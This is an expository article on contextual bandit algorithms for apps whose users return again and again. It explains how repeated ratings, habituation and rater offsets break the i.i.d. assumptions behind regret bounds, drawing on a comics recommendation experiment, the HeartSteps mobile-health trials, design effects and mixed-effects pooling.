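# Contextual bandits that learn from the same people over time: when the i.i.d. assumption fails, and what can be done

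## What a contextual bandit is and what its guarantees assume

A contextual bandit is a machine learning problem in which an algorithm (the learner) makes repeated decisions. In each round, the learner observes some information about the situation, called the context, picks one of several options, and receives a reward for that option. It does not find out what the other options would have earned. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payout rates can find the best one only by playing the others too. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the usual applications, such as choosing which news articles, advertisements or products to show a visitor. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) adds clinical trials, where the context describes a patient and the options are treatments.

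Theorists have proved that well-designed learners earn almost as much reward as someone who knew the expected rewards from the start. The proofs rest on assumptions about how rewards are generated. These assumptions are reasonable when each round brings a new person who clicks once and leaves, but much less reasonable when the same few dozen people come back several times a day, remember what they saw yesterday and get tired of it.

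### The protocol and the regret

Lei, Tewari and Murphy (2017), in *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions*, developed a bandit algorithm with one such case in mind. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages physical activity in people who have had a cardiac event and been through rehabilitation, and it can send an activity suggestion at any of five times a day. Imagine a similar app with forty users and three options each time: suggest a walk, suggest a stretch, or send nothing. Over ninety days it makes 18,000 choices, all of them for the same forty people. Each choice is a round, and round $t$ goes like this:

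1. The learner observes a context $x_t$, such as the time of day, the weather and how busy the user's calendar is.
2. It picks an action $a_t$, one of the three options.
3. It observes a reward $r_t$, the user's step count over the next thirty minutes.

If the learner suggests a walk, it never observes how far the same user would have walked without the suggestion. The user is the rater, which here means anyone whose reaction supplies the feedback, whether through a score, a click or a step count. The reward is the quantity the designers want to maximise and the feedback is what the learner observes, but the basic model treats them as the same thing.

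A policy is a rule that turns each context into an action, or into a set of probabilities over actions. Write $\mu(a \mid x)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$. The best policy $\pi^*$ picks the action with the highest $\mu(a \mid x)$ in every context, and the learner's standard regret after $T$ rounds is its expected shortfall against that policy:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, \mu(\pi^*(x_t) \mid x_t) - \mu(a_t \mid x_t) \,\big].$$

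The contexts in this sum are the ones that arose while the learner was choosing, so the formula evaluates the comparison policy on the learner's history. This matters a lot once the learner's choices affect which contexts appear.

A typical guarantee is that regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to constants and logarithms. At that rate, four times as many rounds bring only twice the total regret, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. To achieve this, the learner has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action to find out how good it is. If the first two walking suggestions happen to go out in the rain, a learner that always picks the action with the best average so far might never suggest a walk again. The simplest remedy is to choose at random for a while and then commit to whatever looked best. Slivkins shows that a well-tuned version of this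 has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which is worse than $\sqrt{T}$ because the learner keeps exploring bad actions long after it has enough evidence to rule them out.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner treats every action as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. For each action, it takes the average reward so far and adds a margin that shrinks as the action is tried more often. It picks the action with the highest total. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári give a formula for the margin in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. With three actions, noise of standard deviation one and a 5% chance of error, the margin is 1.84 after four tries and 0.37 after a hundred. If walking suggestions have averaged 1.0 over a hundred tries and stretching suggestions 0.2 over four, the total is 1.37 for walking and 2.04 for stretching,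 so the learner suggests a stretch.

Either the stretch turns out to be good, or its total soon falls below the walk's. As long as the true averages lie within the margins, the learner can pick an inferior action only while that action's margin exceeds half the gap between its true average and the best action's, so mistakes become rarer as the margins shrink. The margins shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries, which is right if every try brings new evidence.

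Keeping a separate table of averages for each context becomes impractical when there are very many contexts, since Slivkins's bound for that approach grows with the square root of their number. A common solution is to assume a linear model. A feature vector $z(x,a)$ with $d$ entries describes the context and action together, and the expected reward is $\langle \theta^*, z(x,a) \rangle$ for some unknown weights $\theta^*$. The learner can then use what it learns about walks on sunny Mondays to make choices on sunny Tuesdays.

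The linear version of UCB, often called LinUCB, estimates the weights by least squares with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Around the estimate $\hat\theta$ it draws an ellipsoid that should contain the true weights. It then picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid, which amounts to maximising

$$\langle \hat\theta, z \rangle + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} z_s z_s^\top .$$

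Here $z_s$ is the feature vector of the action chosen in round $s$, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The second term serves as the margin, and it is large for combinations of features that the learner has rarely tried. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many actions. For a finite number of actions, *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{Td}$ up to logarithmic factors, and shows that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{Td}$ by more than such factors.

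Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of optimism. The learner keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown rewards given the data so far. In each round, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, it draws one value for each action from the posterior, takes the action with the highest draw, and updates the posterior with the result. Each action is therefore chosen with its posterior probability of being the best. An action with little data has a wide posterior, so it sometimes produces a high draw and is tried again. In the linear model with Gaussian noise, the learner draws a whole weight vector from the posterior, which ordinary Bayesian regression gives in closed form. According to the same notes, with some restriction on the prior, the expected regret without contexts is of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for $K$ actions, the same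 as for UCB.

A posterior narrows with each observation, just as a UCB margin does, so both methods understate the uncertainty if the model counts forty similar ratings from one person as forty separate pieces of evidence. Thompson sampling has a practical advantage for later analysis because the learner chooses actions with known probabilities.

### What "i.i.d." bundles together

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) observations are fresh draws from one unchanging distribution. In writing on bandits the phrase is shorthand for several claims that can fail separately:

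- Contexts are independent draws from one distribution.
- The expected reward depends only on the present context and action.
- That dependence stays fixed over time.
- The noise, meaning the gap between a reward and its expected value, is independent from round to round.
- Actions do not alter later contexts or rewards.
- Feedback arrives before the next choice and reports the reward truthfully.

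Lei and colleagues state several of these assumptions for their health app: i.i.d. contexts, i.i.d. errors, and actions that do not affect later contexts. They argue that many such apps deliver "micro-interventions" whose effects should be short-lived. Yet they also worry about habituation, a weakening response to a repeated prompt, which their model leaves out. As a sensible precaution, they add a penalty to the objective to keep the policy random enough to give users some variety.

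Few proofs need all of these assumptions. Slivkins's basic setting lets an adversary choose any sequence of contexts in advance, and requires only that the reward for a given context and action come from the same distribution in every round. Change over time is then harmless if the observed context explains it. For example, people may well walk less on weekdays, but this is not a problem if the context includes the day of the week.

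Independent contexts matter when the learner compares whole policies. The method that explores first and commits later scores every candidate policy on the early rounds and keeps the best one. If those rounds all fall in January, that policy may do poorly in July. *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) shows how far this requirement can be relaxed. It keeps a fixed reward distribution for each context and action but lets the contexts follow a wide class of dependent processes, including seasonal shifts in who turns up. With finitely many actions, a learner's average regret can still go to zero for exactly the context processes that would be learnable if it saw the reward of every action. This result holds in the long run and gives no rate, so it doesn't guarantee low regret after 18,000 rounds.

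Other work drops the assumption of a fixed reward function. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) replaces the constant weights $\theta^*$ with weights $\theta_t$ that may differ in every round, keeps the usual condition on the noise, and measures regret against the best action under each round's weights. The Exp4 algorithm, which keeps a running score for each policy in a fixed list, needs no reward distribution. Its regret against the best policy on a list of $M$ policies is of order $\sqrt{KT \log M}$ for any rewards fixed before the first round. Returning users violate this condition because their rewards can depend on the app's earlier choices, as when a person gets bored with walking suggestions after the app has sent too many.

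### The mean-zero noise condition

Linear bandits occupy a middle position. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allow an arbitrary sequence of contexts and available actions, including one that reacts to what the learner did earlier. In return they need a condition on the noise. Writing the reward as $r_t = \langle \theta^*, z_t \rangle + \eta_t$, they require

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\eta_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_t,\ \eta_1, \dots, \eta_{t-1}\big] = 0,$$

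along with a limit on how often the noise takes extreme values. In words: someone who knew every choice so far, the present one included, and all the past noise still could not predict whether the next reward will come out above or below the model's expectation. This is weaker than full independence, since the spread of the noise may depend on the past, within limits.

The condition is there because the learner picks its own data. Ignoring the small penalty, the error in the least-squares estimate is $V^{-1} S_t$, where $S_t = \sum_{s \le t} \eta_s z_s$. In a textbook regression the $z_s$ are fixed beforehand. In a bandit each $z_s$ depends on earlier rewards, and so on earlier noise, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list several earlier papers that made errors by overlooking this. Their own proof uses the fact that $S_t$ is a martingale, a running sum whose next step is zero on average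 given everything before it. They show that $S_t^\top V^{-1} S_t$, which measures the size of this sum, grows no faster than about $d \log t$. If the noise instead had a predictable average of $b$ in a direction that the learner keeps choosing, the same quantity would grow like $b^2 t$. The ellipsoid would eventually exclude the true weights, and the regret bound would no longer hold.

Suppose the app asks for a score out of ten after each message, and one user, Ana, scores everything two points lower than the others. If the model has no term for Ana, her harshness becomes part of the noise, and after a handful of her scores it is predictable that the next will be about two points low. The condition would still hold if raters turned up in a random order and the contexts gave no hint of who they were, but real people answer several messages in a row and at habitual hours. Suppose Ana is mostly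 around when the learner is trying out walks, and Ben, who scores everything two points too high, is mostly around when it is trying out stretches. If a walk message and a stretch message both deserve a six, their average scores will be close to four and eight, and the learner will stop suggesting walks to any of the forty users.

The remedy is to move the predictable part of the noise into the model. A separate baseline for each user captures that user's harshness, but adding forty baselines to ten other features raises $d$ from 10 to 50 and makes a bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$ five times larger. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) applies the same remedy when the noise in earlier rewards affects the current one. Leaving that effect in the noise term would violate the condition, so the paper treats the past noise as part of the context.

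Growing boredom also violates the condition, because past actions alone can predict the error. If a suggestion works less well each time it is repeated, a model without a term for repetition will overestimate the reward by a growing amount. Adding the number of recent repeats to the context makes the noise satisfy the condition again, provided the model also gets the shape of the decline right. The theorem then applies, because it allows contexts to depend on the learner's past actions.

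It guarantees less in that case than one would hope. Suppose a walking suggestion adds 500 steps at first but only 50 after a few weeks of daily use. Sending it is still better than sending nothing on any given day, so a learner that sends it every day has a standard regret of zero. If two days of rest restored the full effect, sending it every third day would have averaged 167 extra steps a day. Counting that loss requires policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what another policy would have earned if used from the start.

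Abélès, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise*, weaken the noise condition itself. They consider it unrealistic for choosing advertisements, since recent browsing and exposure to similar content affect whether someone clicks. They let the noise be predictable from the past as long as the predictability fades. Given everything up to $d$ rounds ago (here $d$ is a lag, not the number of features), the expected noise may be at most $\phi_d$ in size, and $\phi_d$ shrinks as $d$ grows. Their learner ignores the latest rounds when it chooses, because the noise in those rounds is still correlated with the present. If $\phi_d$ falls exponentially, like $e^{-d/\tau}$, regret matches the usual linear bound up to a factor of about $\tau \log T$.

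This bound is of limited use for returning users. Ana's harshness never fades, so $\phi_d$ never approaches zero, and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, which guarantees nothing. Even a passing mood can make the bound very large, because $\tau$ counts rounds. In the forty-user app, a mood that lasts a day spans 200 rounds, and $200 \times \sqrt{18{,}000}$ is about 27,000, more than the total number of rounds. The learner must also know in advance how quickly the dependence fades. The proof also requires the sets of available actions, including their contexts, to be fixed beforehand, which rules out the count of recent repeats that the ordinary theorem can allow.

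### Bandits and Markov decision processes

Most of these difficulties have a natural home in a larger model. In a Markov decision process (MDP) the world has a state $s_t$, the reward depends on the state and the action, and the next state follows a distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Murphy describes the contextual bandit as the special case in which the next state depends on neither the previous state nor the action. All that carries over from one round to the next is the learner's knowledge. (This is a stricter definition than the linear theorems need, since they allow any sequence of contexts.)

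In a bandit, a fully informed decision-maker takes the best action for the present context every time, and no other policy gets more reward. In an MDP, it may accept a poor reward now to reach a better state. If the state includes recent repeats, an MDP learner could discover that silence today increases the reward from tomorrow's suggestion, which a bandit learner cannot represent.

A bandit can still be useful for returning users because it needs less data than an MDP learner. An MDP learner has to estimate how states change as well as their rewards, and the state has to contain whatever matters about the past. Defining the state as a person's entire history would always meet this requirement, but no two of the forty users will ever share an entire history, and a learner cannot estimate much from states it visits only once. The designer therefore has to decide which few features of the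 past to keep, and that depends on which assumption is failing and why.

The data alone may not be enough to identify the cause of a change. If scores for walking suggestions decline over three weeks, people may have become bored with them, the weather may have turned, or Ana may be answering more often. Resting the suggestions would help only in the first case. The table sorts the failures by cause. "Outside drift" is change that would have happened whatever the learner did, and "learner-caused change" is change caused by the learner's earlier actions.

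| Failure | Cause | Assumption that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A rater is always harsher or more generous than others | The person | Noise has mean zero given the past |
| A mood carries over from one rating to the next | The person | Noise is independent across rounds |
| Tastes shift with the season or with life events (outside drift) | The passage of time | The reward function stays fixed |
| Different people or situations turn up than before | The passage of time | Contexts come from one distribution |
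| Repetition dulls enjoyment or response (learner-caused change) | The learner's own actions | Actions do not alter later rewards |
| A message changes what the person does next, and so the next context (also learner-caused) | The learner's own actions | Actions do not alter later contexts |
| The result of an action becomes known only some rounds later | The reporting | Feedback is prompt |
| A score misstates what the person experienced | The reporting | Feedback is truthful |

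## Evidence that people's responses depend on what they were shown before

One way to tell whether people's responses changed because of the learner or because of something outside it is to show two groups the same items, changing only the order. If each kind of item has a fixed distribution of ratings, as the standard bandit model assumes, the two groups' average ratings for each kind should differ only by chance.

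### The comics experiment

In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test with newspaper comics. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and asked them each to read fifty comics and rate their enjoyment of each one from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, each of which was one action for the bandit: a family strip, an office strip, a gag strip and two sets of political cartoons, one conservative and one liberal. The researchers chose comics because they are quick to read and most people have weaker opinions about them than about, say, music.

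One group of 40 people saw the five series in rotation, one comic from each at a time. A second group of 38 saw all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same fifty comics, and the ten in each series always came in the same order. To keep people attentive, the researchers made them wait at least ten seconds before submitting each score and asked them to count the characters in the comic. Across the whole study, 316 of the 360 people who finished passed these checks.

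Average ratings were higher under rotation than under blocks in all five series. The table shows the difference (rotation minus blocks) for everyone, for people who read comics daily, and for people who read them less often.

| Series | Everyone (95% interval) | p-value | Daily readers | Occasional readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.290 (0.042 to 0.549) | 0.025 | −0.394 | 0.784 |
| Gag | 0.132 (−0.096 to 0.371) | 0.275 | −0.556 | 0.635 |
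| Conservative politics | 0.445 (0.158 to 0.744) | 0.004 | −0.694 | 1.274 |
| Office | 0.047 (−0.196 to 0.290) | 0.694 | −0.647 | 0.552 |
| Liberal politics | 0.573 (0.301 to 0.837) | below 0.001 | −0.664 | 1.475 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. Liu and colleagues describe shuffling the 78 people between the "rotation" and "blocks" groups 10,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same, and recomputing the gap between the groups after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the observed one. If order makes no difference, random shuffles should often produce gaps that large.

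Testing five series gives five chances of a false alarm, so the researchers applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values. With a 10% chance of any false alarm across the five tests, the results were significant for the family strip and both sets of political cartoons. At the more usual 5% level, the family strip's result would not be significant.

A gap between the two groups' ratings of one series could also come from the series' place in the session. In the block group, people read the first series fresh and the last after forty other comics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reading fifty comics in one sitting is unusual and may bore people. If ratings fell by a steady amount with each comic, whatever the series, blocks would raise ratings for the first series, lower them for the last, and leave the average over all five unchanged. The gap in average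 ratings is therefore a better measure of the harm from repetition. The average was 0.30 points higher with rotation than with blocks (6.33 against 6.03).

### Could generous raters explain the result?

Different people rated the comics in the two groups, so a few extra generous raters in one group would also produce a gap. The published intervals understate this risk because of how the researchers bootstrapped them, that is, redrew the data at random many times to see how much the result varies. They redrew the ratings separately at each position in the sequence, so one artificial reader's ten office comics could have scores from ten different people.

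In the real data, all the low scores from Ana, the harsh rater in the forty-user app, land in the same group. Redrawing scatters her scores, dropping some and duplicating others, so her harshness has much less effect on the group's average. Redrawing whole people, each with all their ratings, would avoid this.

Other figures in the study roughly indicate how much this matters. Liu and colleagues report a range of 216 to 417 for the total score in the rotation group and label it a 95% confidence interval. The range must describe the spread between people, because an interval for the group's average would be narrower even if half of the 40 people had given every comic a 1 and the other half a 9. It implies that people's average ratings have a standard deviation of a little over one point.

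With about forty people in each group, the average gap then has a standard error of about 0.25, roughly twice that implied by the published intervals. The overall gap of 0.30 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. The gap of 0.573 for the liberal cartoons is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is borderline with five tests, and the results of the other four tests are not statistically significant.

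The permutation test should not have this problem, because it keeps each person's ratings together when it shuffles. However, the published p-values don't look like they came from such a test. A gap of 0.290 with a p-value of 0.025 implies a standard error of about 0.13, which matches the bootstrapped intervals but is about half the standard error implied by the spread between people. The code may have shuffled individual ratings instead. The researchers have released the data, so rerunning the test by person would settle the matter.

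The apparent preference of daily readers for blocks could easily be noise. The comparison is between 17 people and 16, and the average gap is −0.59 with a standard error of about 0.38. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Occasional readers show the opposite sign, and all five series agree within each type of reader. But the same people rated all five series, so one batch of harsh raters would shift all five together.

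The result for occasional readers is harder to attribute to chance. The average gap between the groups of 23 and 22 people is 0.94, with a standard error of about 0.33. The gap also widened during the session, as one would expect if these readers gradually tired of the repetition. An unlucky assignment of people should instead produce a steady gap, because a harsh rater is presumably harsh throughout. Liu and colleagues found a roughly steady gap for daily readers.

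The researchers suggest that occasional readers may want variety because they are still exploring their interests, or that the two types of reader may differ in how fast they reach satiation (enjoyment declines with repeated exposure and usually recovers after a rest). Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers made this split as a follow-up to their main result, and they could also have split readers by age, most familiar genre or favourite genre, which their survey asked about. A repeat of the experiment could ask everyone to rate the same few comics before the two orders diverge. Subtracting each person's average rating of those comics from their later ratings would remove most of the differences in how generously people rate.

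### Total ratings and satisfaction afterwards

Liu and colleagues assigned each of the other participants to one of four bandit algorithms or let them choose each series themselves. The algorithms were UCB, Thompson sampling, explore-then-commit (with six comics for exploration), and epsilon-greedy, which picks the series with the best average rating 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Each algorithm learned only from the ratings of the person it was serving. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the sequence had captured their preferences well and whether they would rather choose comics for themselves.

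| Method | People | Average total rating (maximum 450) | Felt it captured their preferences | Would rather choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 39 | 324.5 | 77% | 59% |
| UCB | 40 | 323.7 | 75% | 50% |
| Own choice | 74 | 319.4 | 81% | 72% |
| Rotation | 40 | 316.5 | 78% | 63% |
| Thompson sampling | 44 | 312.4 | 73% | 68% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 41 | 307.6 | 80% | 59% |
| Blocks | 38 | 301.6 | 63% | 66% |

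Epsilon-greedy had the lowest total of the four algorithms but the highest satisfaction in hindsight. With groups of this size, neither difference is reliable. In hindsight, 33 of 41 people were satisfied with epsilon-greedy, compared with 30 of 40 for UCB, and the totals were also close. If the pattern did hold, it would be a problem for a designer who uses the sum of immediate ratings as the reward. Liu and colleagues present this part of the study as exploratory.

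The clearest result is that the block order came last on both measures. Satisfaction in the block group was 18 points lower than among people who chose for themselves, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 35. When asked whether they had given a comic a score of five or more, people in the block group answered correctly 58% of the time, compared with roughly 70% or more for every other method.

Explore-then-commit can also show long runs of one series, yet it had the highest total of all. This may be because it is designed to repeat a series the reader likes, while the block order takes everyone through all five. Even if repetition does some harm, it may still be better than switching to a series the person enjoys less.

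### Activity suggestions in HeartSteps

The comics experiment lasted less than half an hour, whereas the first HeartSteps trial followed people for six weeks and measured what they did instead of asking for ratings. It was a micro-randomised trial, meaning that it randomised each person repeatedly instead of assigning them once to a treatment or control group. Researchers enrolled 44 sedentary adults. The main analysis left out seven of them, three because of technical problems and four because they dropped out early (Liao, Klasnja and Murphy, 2019, *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*).

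Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomly chose between a walking suggestion (probability 0.3), a suggestion to stand up or stretch (0.3) and no suggestion (0.4). It sent nothing when the person was driving, was already walking or had turned suggestions off. A wristband counted steps over the next 30 minutes.

Qian, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, estimated that a suggestion of either type raised the step count by about 14% on average, with a 95% interval that just included zero. When they modeled the effect as changing linearly from day to day, they estimated that a suggestion increased steps by about 66% on the first day and 16% on day 21, but reduced them by 21% on day 42.

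Yu and Qian (2024), in *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data*, reanalysed the trial and found that a walking suggestion slightly more than doubled the half-hour step count at the start. The effect then fell with each of the 210 decision points, and the fitted line reaches zero after about four weeks. They detected no reliable effect of the stretching suggestions.

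Yu and Qian also fitted flexible curves to the minute-by-minute data, which let the decline take any smooth shape. They found significant benefits mostly in the first quarter of the study, up to about day 10. The negative effect on day 42 may therefore come partly from fitting a straight line. If the true effect drops quickly and then stays near zero, a line that fits the early drop will fall below the true effect by the end of the study. In the flexible curves, the stretching suggestions had a larger initial effect than the walking suggestions but lost it sooner, and Yu and Qian propose that people habituated to them particularly quickly.

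A second trial found a similar decline. *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity* describes a micro-randomised trial in which 93 students received motivational and feedback texts. The texts may have increased steps from one day to the next, but the effect shrank over time.

### Did the earlier prompts cause the decline?

Randomisation makes the estimate for any one day trustworthy, because chance decided who got a suggestion at each moment, but it doesn't make the comparison between day 1 and day 42 as trustworthy. By day 42 the participants had received many suggestions, but they had also owned the wristband for six weeks. Their initial enthusiasm for the study may have faded, and they may already have made the easy changes to their routine. Any of these other changes could weaken the response to a suggestion even if the app had sent hardly any before.

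The trial provides little evidence to separate these explanations, because everyone had the same chances of receiving suggestions throughout, so the number of past suggestions rose almost in proportion to the number of days in the study. People were available at about 80% of decision points, so the average participant received about 100 suggestions over the six weeks and about 50 by day 21. Among people with average availability, chance alone would put most of them between 41 and 59 by that day. The distinction matters for a learning algorithm because, if the novelty of the whole study is wearing off, pausing the suggestions only means that people receive fewer of them during the weeks when they still work.

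Past suggestions are also built into the definition of the effect. Write $\bar A_{t-1}$ for the sequence of suggestions that the trial had sent or withheld before time $t$. Qian and colleagues define the effect of a suggestion at time $t$ as

$$\beta(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, Y(\bar A_{t-1}, 1) - Y(\bar A_{t-1}, 0) \,\big|\, \text{available at } t \,\big],$$

where $Y(\bar A_{t-1}, 1)$ is the step count after that history if the app sends a suggestion now, and $Y(\bar A_{t-1}, 0)$ is the step count if it doesn't. The average runs over the histories that the trial's own schedule produced. Qian and colleagues give the example of one app that sends a suggestion every other day and another that sends four a day. Users of the second may be so tired of it that one more suggestion does nothing. An estimate from a trial with two or three suggestions a day therefore need not hold for a bandit that goes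 on to send one a week.

The number of recent suggestions is more useful evidence than the total, because two people on the same day of the study may have received quite different numbers over the past few days, mostly by chance. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, summarised recent exposure in a "dosage" variable. At each decision point, the old dosage is multiplied by 0.95, and one is added if the app has sent a suggestion since the previous point. In the data from the first HeartSteps trial, a higher dosage was associated with a smaller immediate effect of the next suggestion and with fewer steps later on. The researchers used this result to design the algorithm for the second trial, which holds back suggestions that seem likely to reduce later steps by more than they increase steps now.

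This is better evidence for habituation than a decline over time would be, but dosage also depends on time. It starts at zero and takes about twelve days to get within 5% of its long-run average, which is near 10 at the trial's rate of suggestions. After that, it varies randomly by only about 1.6. Most of the variation in the early part of the study therefore comes from the initial climb, which is also when the suggestions lost most of their effect. Liao and colleagues describe testing each candidate variable separately, with the previous half-hour's steps as a control, so their test would not have distinguished the effect of a high dosage from that of a later day.

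Availability is another problem because the app sent nothing to people who were already walking, so a low dosage may simply reflect an active week. People in an active week probably also take more steps later on, which would make suggestions look harmful even if they had no effect. A stricter analysis would compare people on the same day of the study who had been available equally often.

### Randomising the history itself

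The cleanest solution is to randomise how much exposure people have had and then treat everyone alike. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) develops the theory for people who make decisions with advice from an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) splits the effect of the advice at time $t$ into two parts,

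$$\tau_t = \delta_t + \Delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the immediate effect and $\Delta_t$ is the part due to habituation. The second part can arise because experienced users follow the advice more or less often than new users do. It can also arise because following the advice has different consequences for them, for example if they have learned when the algorithm tends to be wrong.

The same idea would work for activity suggestions. Half of the participants could wear the wristband for three weeks without receiving any suggestions, while the other half received them as usual. From day 22 the app would randomise suggestions for everyone. Both halves would have been in the study equally long, so a larger effect among the people who had received none would be evidence that the earlier suggestions had made the others less responsive. The HeartSteps trial had no group that went without suggestions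 for the first few weeks.

Experiments on commercial platforms can vary exposure for far more people, but the recommender system reacts to what those people do, which complicates the comparison. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that added sleep-reminder videos to people's feeds and examined which other kinds of video the system then recommended. The researchers used the first video of each session as a check, because more than 99% of the reminders appeared after it and so should not have affected it. They found no systematic change in which kinds of video came first.

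The check is weaker than it sounds, because the data contain only the first twenty recommendations per person per day, and many people open an app several times a day. The researchers estimate that up to 80 or 90% of these recommendations may already reflect an earlier reminder. They would have needed a record of every session, in order, to separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of what came before it.

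## Correlated ratings: how much repeated feedback from the same people is worth

The 3,900 ratings from the rotation and block groups in the comics experiment came from only 78 people. A bandit with returning users also collects many ratings from relatively few people. How much information those ratings provide depends on how similar each person's ratings are to one another and on what the learner needs to estimate.

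### The design effect

Suppose 20 people each give 50 ratings. Write the $j$-th rating by person $i$ as

$$r_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $u_i$ is the person's lasting offset (about −2 for Ana, the harsh rater), and $e_{ij}$ is independent from one rating to the next. The within-person correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance $\sigma^2$ that comes from the offsets. It is also the correlation between any two ratings by the same person.

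Now average $m$ ratings from each of $n$ people. The offsets contribute $\rho\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of that average, because there are only $n$ of them to average out. The remaining noise contributes $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/nm$. Together they give

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. It is the ratio of the variance to what it would be with the same number of independent ratings. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.3 = 15.7$, so the 1,000 ratings estimate the overall mean about as well as 64 independent ones. A learner that treats the ratings as independent will compute margins of error about four times too narrow, and its 95% intervals will contain the true mean only about 38% of the time.

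| People | Ratings each | Total ratings | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 150.7 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 40 | 450 | 18,000 | 135.7 | 133 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same 20 people barely raises the equivalent number of independent ratings, which can never exceed $n/\rho$, or 67 here. Spreading the original 1,000 ratings over 100 people makes that number four times as large.

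The value of 0.3 is only an example. The formula assumes that two ratings by one person are equally correlated whether they are a minute or a month apart, which is reasonable when the correlation comes from a lasting habit, such as scoring harshly. When it comes from a passing mood, the correlation fades with time, so ratings spaced further apart are more informative, and following the same people for longer continues to add information.

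### When a person's offset cancels

A bandit usually has to estimate how much people prefer one suggestion to another, such as walking to stretching, rather than the overall mean rating. For this comparison, repeated ratings from the same people can be more informative than ratings from independent raters. If each of the 20 people rates 25 walks and 25 stretches, $u_i$ appears in both of that person's averages and cancels in the difference. The variance of the estimated difference is then 30% lower than with independent raters, so the 1,000 ratings give the same precision as about 1,430 independent ones.

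If ten people rate only walks and the other ten rate only stretches, differences between people don't cancel, and the 1,000 ratings are again worth 64 independent ones. With a standard deviation of two points per rating, the standard error of the difference between walks and stretches is 0.11 points in the balanced design and 0.50 in the split one.

Randomising every message for every person, as the first HeartSteps trial did, comes close to the balanced design. An adaptive learner can drift unintentionally towards the split design, as it did with Ana and Ben, who used the app at different stages of the learner's exploration. A context feature can also act as a proxy for a person. If Ana is the only user awake at five in the morning, a model with a term for the hour will attribute her harsh ratings to the early hour. If the app has mostly sent walking suggestions at that hour, the model may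 attribute the ratings to those suggestions instead. In a trial with fixed randomisation, more data would gradually correct the mistake, but a bandit may stop sending walking suggestions before that happens.

Cancellation also requires each person's offset to be the same for both actions, but Ana may dislike walks in particular. If people's preferences between the two actions vary with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error in the balanced design rises from 0.11 to about 0.25, and more ratings from the same 20 people cannot bring it below 0.22. This error matters a lot to a designer choosing one message for future users, but for a learner that serves these 20 people, the differences between them are worth learning.

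### Partial pooling and mixed-effects bandits

A separate bandit for each person would learn those differences eventually, but each new user's bandit would start with no data. A single shared bandit learns quickly but treats everyone alike. A mixed-effects model is a compromise in which each person has their own parameters, drawn from a common distribution that the learner estimates from everyone's data.

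The simplest case is the offset. After $m$ ratings, the best linear estimate of $u_i$ multiplies the gap between the person's average and the overall mean by

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, this weight is 0.30 after one rating, 0.68 after five and 0.96 after fifty. If Ana's first five scores average two points below everyone else's, the model estimates her offset at about −1.4, because some of the gap is probably chance. This adjustment is called partial pooling. The same calculation applies to a person's response to walking suggestions, which usually matters more for a bandit than the offset.

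Tomkins and colleagues' IntelligentPooling algorithm combines Thompson sampling with a model of this kind that has random effects for users and time. *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) lists it among the pooling algorithms that digital health trials have used. IntelligentPooling needs a correct linear model of the whole reward, including how much people would have walked anyway.

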